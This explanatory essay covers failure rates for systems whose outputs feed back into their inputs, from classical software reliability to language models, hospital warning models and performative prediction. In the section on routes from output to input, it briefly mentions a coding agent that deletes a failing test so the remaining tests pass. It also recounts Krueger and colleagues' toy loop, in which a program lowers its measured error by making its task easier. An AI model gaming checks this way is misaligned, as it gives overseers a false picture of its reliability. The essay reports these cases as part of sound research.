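# Stating a failure rate for an AI system whose actions change its own future inputs

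## What a failure rate assumes about the conditions of use

Reliability engineering estimates how often a system will fail in service, which helps engineers and regulators decide whether a reactor's shutdown system, an aircraft's flight controls or a telephone exchange is fit for use. A failure rate, such as one failure in ten thousand requests or one in a hundred million hours of running, always refers to stated conditions of use. In the standard theory, those conditions come from outside the system. Weather, machinery and customers present it with work, and how well it handles one piece of work doesn't affect what arrives next.

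For some AI systems, however, the conditions of use depend partly on what the system has already done. A recommender shapes what people watch and then learns from what they watch. A large trading program moves the prices that it reads a moment later. An autonomous agent (a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal without step-by-step instruction) may edit a file and later rely on it. For such systems, it is unclear what a failure rate of "one in ten thousand" would be a fraction of. The problem is easiest to see by comparison with the classical theory of failure rates, which engineers developed for ordinary software and researchers have begun to apply to language models.

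### Why a deterministic program has a failure probability

A demand is one occasion on which a system must respond correctly, such as an alarm condition for a shutdown system, a query for a database, or a task for an assistant. The operational profile is the probability distribution over the demands and conditions that a system meets in use. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, described it as a program's inputs and their relative frequencies, and treated the exact input at each moment as a random selection.

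The probability of failure on demand, or PFD, is the chance that the system fails on one demand from that profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets it out for a deterministic program as a sum over all possible demands x:

PFD = Σ P(x) · F(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of demand x under the profile, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 otherwise. The sum is the total probability of the demands on which the program fails.

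A system that runs continuously, such as a flight controller, needs a measure over time instead. Its failure rate, or hazard, is the chance of failure per unit of time (or per step of execution) given no failure so far. If the failure rate is a constant λ per hour, the chance of running t hours without failure is e^(−λt). Similarly, the chance of getting through n independent demands without failure is (1 − PFD)^n, where PFD is the probability of failure on demand.

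A deterministic program can have a PFD because nobody knows in advance which inputs will arrive. Software does not wear out, and the same program given the same input in the same internal state will produce the same output, right or wrong, until somebody changes the code. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for the European Space Agency, explains that a fault that has shown itself once will show itself whenever the same circumstances recur, but the sequence of failures is not deterministic because it depends on which circumstances come up. Testers also do not know where all the faults are, and the confidence levels discussed below account for that uncertainty.

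Suppose a program receives two types of demand. It never fails on type A, and it fails on 1% of type-B demands, always the same 1%. If type B makes up 1% of use, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 demands. If the same program is used at a site where type B makes up 20% of use, the PFD is 0.002, or one in 500. The chance of at least one failure in 1,000 demands rises from about 10% to about 86%.

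For the same reason, counting faults is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao describes a study by E. N. Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults would lower the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would lower it by 0.2.

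### Thirty thousand demands without a failure

Suppose a tester wants to show that a PFD is no worse than 0.0001. If the true PFD is p, then n independent demands all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.0001, that probability drops to 5% when n reaches 29,956. After about 30,000 demands without a failure, the tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the PFD is below 0.0001. This means only that either the PFD is below 0.0001 or the test produced a result that had at most a 5% chance of occurring.

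For a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, list a requirement of 30,000 failure-free demands for 95% confidence and 46,000 for 99%. At 95% confidence, the number required is roughly three divided by the target rate. The same arithmetic applies to continuous operation, where a target of one failure in 100 million hours requires 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years. Ladkin and Littlewood warn that statistical evidence alone is rarely enough for critical software.

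The calculation requires a dependable way of recognising failures, and the demands must meet three conditions. It is easy to forget that these conditions are separate because a test rig can satisfy them all at once.

One assumption is that the profile stays fixed, so that demands in the test and in later use follow the same distribution. In the example above, a test of 30,000 demands at the original site would contain about 300 of type B. If none of those 300 fails, the test supports only a failure probability of at most 1% on type B, at 95% confidence. At the site where B makes up 20% of use, that is compatible with a PFD of 0.002, twenty times the certified figure. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions be identical, not merely similar. Their example is software that enters a maintenance mode on a particular combination of inputs and does not perform its critical function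 while in that mode. A supplier's operating history will usually leave out maintenance sessions. If the combination occasionally occurs at a new site, the software will occasionally fail there, even though the two distributions agree at every other point.

A failure rate also assumes that demands are drawn independently. If demands come in blocks of ten that succeed or fail together, 30,000 demands give only 3,000 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.0001 to 0.001. Strigini and Littlewood find independence a reasonable approximation for a reactor protection system, whose demands lie far apart in time. They reject it for flight control, where each set of sensor readings closely resembles the one before, and recommend treating a long series of readings, perhaps a whole mission, as a single input.

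The remaining assumption is that the system does not influence the draws. Conditions are exogenous if they would be the same whatever the system did, and endogenous if they depend on what the system has done. Winter can change a profile, and a two-day storm can make successive demands resemble one another, but both are exogenous. An engineer can learn about them by watching the site before installing the system, but cannot learn this way about conditions that the system will cause once it is running.

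The classical authors recognised some of this. Strigini and Littlewood's diagram of software in operation shows the control system and the plant acting on each other, and they remark that a business product prompts its users to do things its designers never envisaged. Their list of ways to produce test inputs includes recorded traces from an existing installation, which stay the same whatever the software under test does, and simulators of the plant, which can respond to the software. Ladkin and Littlewood relay a smaller case from inside the machine, in which the Linux kernel leaves some of its working memory uninitialised at start-up and uses the contents to seed its random-number generator. Each run thus begins with something left over from the run before, so the sequence of runs does not meet the conditions for the standard arithmetic.

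### The path the inputs take

Even when a system's actions do not affect its inputs, the frequency of each input is not enough to determine the failure rate. In *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, Bishop (1993) studied two Fortran programs from an experiment on software diversity. Both contained known faults and carried out a simple reactor-trip function, reading plant measurements on every cycle and deciding whether to shut the reactor down.

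When the inputs on every cycle were drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the times between failures fitted a constant failure rate. In the next set of tests, each input changed by a small random step per cycle, as real plant readings tend to. The overall fraction of failing cycles barely changed, but the times between failures no longer fitted a constant rate. The chance of a run of exactly n successes fell as a power of n, with an exponent between 1.2 and 1.8. The longer a program had gone without failing, the less likely it was to fail on the next cycle.

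Bishop explains the falling hazard geometrically. Plots of the input space around known failures showed that all 30 defects occupied connected regions, which he calls blobs. Just after a program stops failing, its inputs are still near such a region and may easily re-enter it, whereas after a long run without failure they have probably moved away. The hazard levels off after enough cycles for the inputs to cross their whole range. In one simulation, the defect covered 10% of the input space, so inputs picked uniformly at random would give an average of nine successful cycles between failures. When inputs moved by at most 3% per cycle, the expected number of further successes was over 100 at the start of a run, more than 1,000 after 100 cycles without failure, and over 5,000 in the limit.

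The failure rate also depends on how fast the inputs change. When the steps between inputs are small, the average time between failures is inversely proportional to step size, so failures come sooner when outside conditions change quickly. Bishop contrasts an aircraft flying straight and level with one aborting a landing.

These programs were small, and Bishop concedes that many of their defects were large ones, caught during development and not typical of those that survive into service. But his argument depends only on connected failure regions and inputs that change gradually, and he gives reasons to expect such regions in most programs. Two sites can give such a program the same inputs in the same proportions and still have hazards that differ by a factor of several hundred, so a usable profile has to be a distribution over input paths.

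Bishop's inputs varied independently of what the programs did. In the uniform random tests, however, about half of the faults produced runs of consecutive failures whose lengths did not fit a constant failure rate. Those faults corrupted variables that the program carried from one cycle to the next, so its own error became part of its next input even though the plant measurements were still random.

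### Repairs for a changed or uncertain profile

*Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty* (Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo, 2020) reviews studies that disagree about how much a wrong profile matters. John Musa found that in 99.4% of the configurations he examined, the error in the reliability estimate was less than a fifth of the error in the profile. A case study by Chen and colleagues found that the two errors grew in step. Both results are possible, because changing the mix of demands changes the PFD only to the extent that the program fails more often on some types than on others. If the program in the example had failed on 0.01% of demands of each type, moving type B from 1% to 20% of use would not have changed the PFD. But all its failures are on type B, so the estimate is wrong by a factor of twenty.

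Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* recalculates the bound on failure probability when the conditions of use change. It starts from software that developers correct as they test. If a fault causes a failure with probability λ per test, the probability that it goes undetected through T tests and then causes a failure on the next is λ(1 − λ)^T. This probability is highest when λ is about 1/T, because testing tends to expose faults with a larger λ and faults with a smaller λ seldom cause failures. The maximum is below 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718, so a program with N faults has a failure probability below N/(eT) after T tests.

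To carry that figure over to new conditions, Bishop divides the program into segments of code and, for each one, divides how often it will run in use by how often it ran in testing. The bound is multiplied by the average of these ratios, weighted by the length of each segment. The simplest example has a root segment and two branches, each ten lines long. If testing sends half the runs down each branch and later use sends 99% down one of them, the ratios average 1 and the bound stays the same. If testing sends 99% down one branch and later use splits evenly, the less-tested branch runs fifty times as often as it did in testing, and the bound rises by a factor of 17.2. In some cases one can compute the largest possible factor for any change of profile.

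That would be a strong result for systems that shape their own conditions, if its premises held. The method assumes that a code segment's failure probability varies only with how often the segment runs. Bishop admits that this is open to challenge, because the same code can run equally often on values that are more likely to make it fail. If types A and B pass through the same lines, the scale factor stays at 1 while the PFD rises twentyfold. A neural network is always close to that situation, because it performs much the same arithmetic on every input and its success depends on the values. Except in the worst case, the method also requires the new profile, which isn't known before the run if the system alters its surroundings.

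Pietrantuono and colleagues treat the mix of inputs as unknown. They divide the inputs into types and assign each type an uncertain share of use and an uncertain failure probability. The expected PFD is the sum, over types, of expected share times expected failure probability. They represent the mix with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard Bayesian description of unknown shares that add up to one, and update it with every demand in actual use, so the assessor does not need to know the new profile beforehand. If an assessor begins with a 1% share for type B, weighted as 100 observations, and 200 of the next 1,000 demands are of type B, the expected share becomes 201/1,100, or about 18%. With a 1% failure probability on B, the expected PFD rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0018.

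The main assumption, stated explicitly, is that a change of profile alters the shares of the types but not the distribution of inputs within each type. A system whose actions made the hard cases within type B more common would violate this assumption. The updating rule also treats demands as draws from one fixed set of shares, regardless of their order. If B's share is rising because the program keeps generating type-B work, the estimate lags behind the actual share. Pietrantuono and colleagues propose monitoring for such changes and recomputing, which shortens the lag but does not forecast how the shares will change as the system continues to act.

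A formal proof involves no sampling, but it still depends on assumptions about the conditions of use. It shows mathematically that a program meets its specification on every input the proof covers, frequent or rare, so it relies on a model of the environment instead of a profile. A proof about a pump controller might establish that the tank never overflows, provided that the inflow stays under 40 litres a second and the valve closes within two seconds of a command. Engineers can include feedback in such a model, with equations for how the tank responds to the pump, which a fixed profile doesn't allow. But suppose the model leaves out wear, and the controller's constant switching wears the valve until it takes four seconds to close. The tank can then overflow without contradicting the theorem, because the valve no longer meets the two-second condition. Someone still has to estimate how often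 the model's conditions will hold in use, and that depends partly on what the controller does.

### Language models

Zhao applies the classical theory to large language models, the programs behind current chat assistants. An earlier framework, HIP-LLM, supplies the definition of reliability as the probability of failure-free operation over a given number of future tasks, sampled independently from a given operational profile. This definition assumes that the profile is fixed and that the tasks are drawn independently.

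A reliability figure therefore depends on the user's tasks as well as the model. In the HIP-LLM evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If those scores held in real use, someone who drew 90% of their tasks from the easier set would see about 13% of all their tasks fail, and someone with the opposite mix would see about 41% fail. These mixes are illustrative, as are the ones in the evaluation, which were not measured from real use.

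The PFD sum's 0 or 1 for each demand fits language models poorly, because a single demand, such as a particular question about a bill, can succeed in one wording and fail in another. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues, who changed only the formatting of prompts, keeping the meaning, and saw the accuracy of the model LLaMA-2-13B vary by up to 76 percentage points. Zhao proposes estimating, for each demand, the probability of meeting the requirement across the wordings that the system's users actually use. F(x) then becomes a number between 0 and 1, and estimating it requires separate evidence about how people write.

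Draws within a conversation are not independent, since the model's earlier replies affect the user's later prompts. Zhao handles this as Strigini and Littlewood handled flight control, by treating the whole conversation as one demand and resetting the context between conversations. In the worked example, a customer-support assistant for billing disputes is acceptable only if the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability of a serious failure per conversation is below 2.5%. The estimate is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support acceptance. These numbers are hypothetical, and Zhao presents the method as a research agenda that nobody has yet validated as a whole.

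The case is also easier to assess because the assistant cannot change an account. It reads an account summary, answers questions and recommends escalation, so its errors do not affect later billing records except through what customers do with its advice. Zhao excludes systems with wider powers and leaves a full reliability framework for agents to further research. For an agent, the unit of assessment might have to be a complete mission, with explicit rules for ending and resetting it, because earlier actions can change later conditions and the risk of failure.

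## How a system's outputs become its later inputs

If the billing assistant in Zhao's example could issue refunds, a customer's next account summary might contain the result of the assistant's last mistake. Its errors would then count as failures and also affect which demands it faced later.

### The loop, step by step

The model describes the system's surroundings by a state, s. The state covers everything that affects what the system meets next, such as the traffic on the roads, the condition of the patients on a ward, or the notes that a program has stored for itself. Each step t then has four parts:

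1. The environment is in state s_t.
2. It produces a demand x_t, drawn from a distribution P(x | s_t) that depends on the state.
3. The system responds with an output y_t.
4. The environment moves to a new state s_{t+1}, drawn from a distribution Q(s′ | s_t, x_t, y_t).

Conditions are exogenous in the special case where y_t drops out of the last part. The environment may still change from step to step, but a tester can record the changes once and replay them to any number of candidate systems. When y_t stays in, the chance of failure at step t is

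Σ P_t(x) · F(x)

F(x) is still the chance that the system fails on demand x, and P_t(x) is the average of P(x | s) over the states the environment may have reached by step t with this system running in it. A different system would have a different P_t, even at the same site with the same customers.

Suppose a customer-support assistant fails on 5% of new questions and half of follow-up questions, and every failure brings the customer back with a follow-up. Out of 1,000 new questions, the assistant fails on 50, then on 25 of the 50 follow-ups, and so on, until there have been 100 follow-ups and 100 failures. It has failed on 100 of 1,100 questions, or 9.1%. Now suppose the company had tested it beforehand on records from human staff, who failed on 1% of new questions and 10% of follow-ups. Their 1,000 new questions led to only 11 follow-ups, so the test would have given a failure rate of about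 5.5%. The assistant was equally likely to fail on each kind of question in both cases, but in use its own failures produced more follow-ups, which it handled worse than new questions.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this phenomenon in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An auto-induced shift is a change in a system's input distribution caused by its own outputs. Snow would be a different kind of shift for a crash-prediction program trained only on summer data, because the program doesn't cause the snow. Krueger et al. also stress that auto-induced shift can be desirable. For example, a good collision alert makes drivers brake, so the crash it predicted doesn't happen.

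Krueger and colleagues built a small loop that shows how a program's effect on its own inputs can distort its measured error. In every round the program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second does not vary in the next round. Suppose both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1. A program that always predicts zero has an average squared error of 1 on each number, or 2 in total. A program that always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number and zero for the second has an error of about 1.25 on the first and none on the second. Its measured error is lower even though its predictions are worse, because it has made the task easier. Krueger and colleagues used the loop to test which training methods would find this shortcut.

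Other versions of the loop differ in which steps they include. Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI*, include the users. Each user has private circumstances and responds to the system's output with some probability, and after a delay the developers retrain the system on a filtered total of what the users did. Zhou and colleagues point out that data gathered before a system is running cannot show how people respond to it, however much is collected. Work on "performative prediction", surveyed by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, often leaves out the intermediate steps and uses a function called the distribution map, which gives the data distribution that results from deploying each model. The term "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I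 promise" does something instead of describing something.

### Routes from output to input

People respond to what a system tells them. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation system that predicts the fastest way home from a concert. If enough drivers take the recommended side road, it becomes congested and is no longer the fastest route. People may also deliberately try to change a system's output. If families discover that a model of student success counts the books in the household, they can buy books, which may change a university's decision without changing the student.

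Outputs can also enter later training data. Zhou and colleagues imagine a lender that offers $50,000 to anyone who has never defaulted and nothing to anyone else. People with lower incomes default more often on loans that large, and the lender then refuses them. Its records now contain their defaults but no later repayments, so a scoring model that learns from those records will rate similar applicants as poor risks. If the lender had instead capped loans at three times the applicant's salary, the same people might have repaid and built a credit history. The European Commission's proposal for an AI regulation, which Zhou and colleagues quote, requires the makers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale to deal with such feedback loops. This requirement does not cover systems that never retrain, although they can still affect their own inputs in other ways.

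A system with fixed parameters may read its own earlier output. An assistant might summarise a long conversation and wrongly note that the customer has cancelled an order, when the customer had only asked how to cancel. An hour later it reads the note and refuses to change the delivery address. The faults that corrupted stored variables in Bishop's programs worked the same way. Krueger and colleagues reduce the idea to a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent's opponent in each round is its own previous move. An agent that defects in one round therefore faces a defector in the next.

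Outputs may also change files, markets or physical surroundings. After a coding agent deletes a failing test, its next test run shows the remaining tests passing. A trading program that sells part of a large holding lowers the price it will get for the rest. The pump controller in the earlier example wore out its own valve.

Other automated systems can react as well. Suppose two booksellers use programs to price the same book, one set to charge 0.998 times the rival's price and the other 1.27 times. Each round of repricing multiplies the price by about 1.27, so after ten rounds the book costs more than ten times its original price. Either program would set reasonable prices if the rival's prices did not depend on its own.

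### Frequencies, answers and new demands

Feedback can change how often known demands occur. This changes P(x) in the sum but not F(x), as with the support assistant's follow-up questions. A tester who has measured separate failure rates for new questions and follow-ups can still combine them in the new proportions, once those are known. Machine-learning researchers call a change in the mix of inputs covariate shift.

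Feedback can also change which answer is correct for a given demand, a change called concept shift. The navigation system may receive the same request and traffic readings on two evenings, but the side road is the right answer only on the evening when few other drivers follow the advice. Similarly, Kehrenberg and colleagues note that if a bank's model predicts a high risk of default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. An applicant with the same income and payment record then has a different true risk from before. In these cases F(x) has changed, so reweighting the old test results will give the wrong failure rate even if the new proportions are right.

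Some feedback produces demands that could not have occurred before. The booksellers' programs may reach prices at which no paperback has ever sold, and an agent that reorganises a shared disk may then have to work with an arrangement of files that no human-run project contained. These demands had zero probability in the test, so the test provides no direct evidence about them. If new demands make up just 1% of use and the system fails on half of them, they add 0.005 to the probability of failure on demand (PFD), fifty times the bound that 30,000 failure-free demands would support.

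### Warning models in hospitals

A clinical warning model uses a patient's measurements to estimate how likely the patient is to deteriorate, so that staff can step in early to prevent it. When they succeed, the prediction turns out false, which makes the model's failures hard to count.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would deteriorate without extra care. Its precision, the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, is 60%. The hospital then starts acting on the flags, and treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 60. Now 30 of the 100 deteriorate, so measured precision is 30%, although the model is unchanged. If the model also misses 20 patients who deteriorate, it caught 60 of 80 cases, or 75%, before the hospital acted on the flags. Afterwards it appears to catch 30 of 50, or 60%. If treatment prevented deterioration in 54 of the 60, measured precision would fall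 to 6%.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the more effective a model and the treatment it prompts, the faster the model will appear to degrade. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure holds, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. They warn that successful treatment may therefore lead staff to lose trust in the model and stop using it.

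In the example above, the hospital records 70 apparent false alarms. Forty are real false alarms and 30 are patients whom the treatment saved, but nothing in an individual patient's record shows which. To separate them, the hospital has to know what would have happened without the alert. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, which randomly assign units or hospitals to use the model or not. If the model also ran silently in the comparison wards, its precision there would still be 60%, and the gap between the wards would show the benefit of acting on it. But such trials can take years, and patients and practice may change in the meantime.

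A prediction can also cause the outcome it forecasts. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model gives a transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance. The patient doesn't receive ECMO and dies. The same happens to other transplant patients with the condition, and after retraining on their records the model predicts 0%. ECMO might meanwhile have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital would have no data to show it.

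### Retraining on records that the model has altered

When a model's performance drops, the usual remedy is to retrain it on recent data, which makes sense if the cause came from outside the system. During the first wave of COVID-19, for example, the pattern of sepsis alerts changed at several hospitals, and one temporarily switched its alerts off.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated retraining a model on records that its own use had changed. They used 130,000 intensive-care admissions from a Boston hospital and five Mount Sinai facilities in New York. In one experiment, they divided the Boston data into ten periods of equal length and trained a model to predict death on one period. They set the alert threshold at a level meant to catch 90% of deaths. To simulate the model's use in the next period, they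 changed between 0 and 75% of the deaths it correctly predicted to survivals, as if staff had averted them. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

A single retraining reduced the model's specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, even when only 5% of correctly predicted deaths were averted. Specificity is the share of survivors the model correctly leaves unflagged, so false alarms rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who dies above one who survives, fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance roughly levelled off after one or two retrainings. The share of new patients' deaths caught at the alert threshold also fluctuated widely from period to period, so a hospital could not have relied on the 10% miss rate it had chosen.

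The averted deaths probably don't explain all of this drop. The simulation also turned 1% of the correct low-risk predictions into deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglect because the model rated them safe. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would die without the model. The model flags 90 of them and staff save four or five, while neglect adds about four deaths among the 396 survivors whom the model correctly left unflagged. These new deaths are among patients who look healthy, so a model has to lower its threshold a long way to catch them. The figures therefore combine the effects of averted deaths and neglect, and they all depend on assumed rates, not on changes observed in a hospital.

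A model can also damage the data for a different model. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. If the first model averted half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. When two models ran side by side, a doctor who acted on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition, so the other model's prediction, based on earlier measurements, no longer applied. In the journal version of the study, summarised in I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* (2023), each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Taking new measurements before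 each prediction would prevent this, but Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes doing so as potentially costly or impractical.

Vaid and colleagues also tried two repairs to the training data, either dropping the patients whose care the model had influenced or marking them with an extra variable. In the retraining experiment, the repairs mostly restored one measure of performance but not specificity. In the experiment on the new model for predicting death, they made no noticeable difference when staff averted many injuries. Both repairs require a record of which predictions staff acted on.

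### Accuracy that rises while patients do worse

Good accuracy after deployment can also hide harm, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). In their main example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with a good forecast, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

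Some invented figures show the effect on accuracy. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and that when everyone received radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survived six months. The model's AUC is then 0.60. Without radiotherapy, only 20 of the fast group survive, and the AUC rises to 0.71 because the 20 additional deaths are all in the group for which the model predicted a worse outcome.

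The general result covers a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature, one treatment, and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. Once the hospital adopts the model, treatment changes for exactly one of the two groups. A higher AUC means that the gap between the groups has widened, but that is good or bad depending on which group has moved:

| What the model predicts, and who receives treatment | Policy before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
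|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome; those likely to do well | Everyone treated | Harmful | Beneficial |
| A good outcome; those likely to do well | No one treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome; those at high risk | Everyone treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome; those at high risk | No one treated | Harmful | Beneficial |

These conditions do not include the model's accuracy on historical data, so the hospital can't conclude from a successful validation study whether the new policy will help or harm.

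Calibration, the other common measure, means that a model's predicted risks match the observed frequencies, so that among patients to whom it gives a 30% risk, 30% have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to patients' outcomes. If a group's risk was 30% before and is still 30%, either the hospital treats that group as it did before or the change in treatment had no effect. A failure rate that holds steady between testing and service therefore suggests that a model meant to change decisions is useless, although an engineer would normally take a steady rate as good news.

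These results come from proofs and numerical experiments, without patient data, and real hospitals seldom treat everyone or no one. But the experiments suggest that harm doesn't require unusual conditions. It appeared without extreme treatment effects, and in some harmful cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Doctors also sometimes treat patients with a poor forecast less aggressively. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare such patients treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

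### When a public forecast can still be correct

Social scientists described this problem long before hospitals had warning models. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a sound bank that fails because depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money.

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* showed that, under fairly mild conditions, a forecast can be right even if publishing it changes the result. Let g(p) be the percentage of the vote that a candidate receives if the forecaster publishes p. If the forecaster publishes 0, the result cannot be lower than the forecast, and if the forecaster publishes 100, it cannot be higher. If g is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result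 jump, then at least one forecast from 0 to 100 must equal the result it produces. Such a forecast is called a fixed point of g.

Suppose a candidate's vote share is 58% minus a fifth of the published forecast, because some voters rally to whoever seems to be losing. A forecast of 50% produces a result of 48%, and a forecast of 48% produces 48.4%. A forecast of 48⅓% is exactly right. The argument shows only that such a forecast exists. To calculate it in advance, the forecaster has to know how voters will react.

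The hospital example breaks the condition of continuity. Suppose doctors treat every patient whose forecast risk is at least 50% and nobody below that. Any forecast of 50% or more leads to treatment, and 30% of the patients deteriorate. Any lower forecast leads to no treatment, and 60% deteriorate, so no single forecast for these patients is correct. If doctors instead treated a share of the patients equal to the forecast risk, a forecast of about 46% would be correct, because treating 46% of the patients would lead to 46% deteriorating. But the patients would do better if doctors treated all of them, since only 30% would then deteriorate.

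## When retraining on a reacting population settles

A forecaster who doesn't know how voters will react can still approach the right forecast by trial and error. Suppose that voters in the election example reacted the same way at every election, and that the forecaster first published 50% and then always published the previous result. The forecasts would be 50%, 48%, 48.4%, 48.32% and so on, approaching 48⅓%. Developers do something similar when they retrain a model on data that its last version helped produce.

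Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this process settles. The distribution map mentioned earlier comes from their paper.

### Retraining round by round

The letter θ stands for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the data distribution that the map assigns to that model, and the loss ℓ(z; θ) for how badly the model does on a data point z. In each round, the developers release the current model θ_t, collect data from D(θ_t) and fit the next model to those data:

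θ_{t+1} = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ_t)

A performatively stable model is already the best fit to the data that its own release produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss of all models when each is evaluated on the data that its own release produces.

A hypothetical repair company's model is a single number θ, the forecast length of a job in hours. Technicians pace themselves by the forecast, so a job takes 1 + εθ hours on average. Here ε is 0.5, so each extra hour in the forecast adds half an hour to the average job. Job lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25 hours. The company fits the forecast by squared error and counts a forecast as a failure if it is off by more than half an hour.

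The mean has the lowest average squared error, so each new forecast is the average job length under the previous forecast. If the company starts with a placeholder forecast of 0, jobs take an hour on average, and the first retrained forecast is 1. Jobs then take an hour and a half on average, and the next forecast is 1.5.

| Forecast (hours) | Average job while it is in use (hours) | Failures on its fitting data | Failures in use |
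|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none collected | 97.7% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.6% | 50.0% |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 4.6% | 16.0% |
| 1.75 | 1.875 | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| 1.875 | 1.9375 | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 4.6% | 4.6% |

Every retrained forecast fails on 4.6% of the jobs in its fitting data, because the half-hour limit is two standard deviations and 4.6% of a normal distribution lies further than that from the mean. In use, the 1-hour forecast is half an hour too short on average, so half the jobs overrun by more than the limit. The usual test on jobs held back from the fitting wouldn't reveal the problem, since those jobs also come from the period when the old forecast was in use. The failure rates in the fitting data and in use agree only when the forecast is 2 hours.

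### Why the rounds converge

The convergence theorem depends on three quantities:

- **Sensitivity, ε,** limits how much the data change when the model changes. If two models are a distance d apart, the distributions that they produce are at most εd apart. Perdomo and colleagues measure this in earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. An extra hour in the forecast moves every job by half an hour, so ε is 0.5.
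- **Smoothness, β,** limits how much a change in the data or the model can alter the slope of the loss. The slope of the squared error (y − θ)² with respect to θ is 2(θ − y). Changing a job's length y by an hour therefore changes the slope by 2, and so does changing θ by an hour, which makes β equal to 2.
- **Strong convexity, γ,** is the least amount by which the slope of the loss rises per unit of θ. For squared error it is also 2.

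Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most ρ. For the repair company, ρ is 0.5 × 2 / 2 = 0.5, and the forecasts in successive rounds are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 hours from their limit.

We can show this by retraining from two models a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so at any given θ the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most βεd. At one of the refitted models, the slope of its own average loss is zero, so the slope of the other loss there is at most βεd. That slope changes by at least γ per unit of θ, so the other loss reaches its minimum within a distance of βεd/γ, or ρd. When ρ is below 1, retraining therefore brings the two models closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a procedure that shrinks every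 distance by a fixed factor below 1 has exactly one fixed point, and repeated retraining leads there. With many parameters the argument is the same, with gradients in place of slopes.

The number of retraining rounds needed to get close to the final failure rate rises steeply as ρ approaches 1. At ε = 0.5, the failure rate of the company's sixth retrained forecast is within 0.05 percentage points of the final rate. If the technicians stretched their jobs by 0.9 hours per forecast hour (ε = 0.9), the stable forecast would be 10 hours and the company would need 40 rounds to get as close. At ε = 1, jobs take an average of one hour longer than forecast, whatever the forecast, so the retrained forecasts rise without end (1, 2, 3, 4 hours and so on). Each new model fails on 97.7% of jobs in use, although it fails on only 4.6% of the data it was fitted to.

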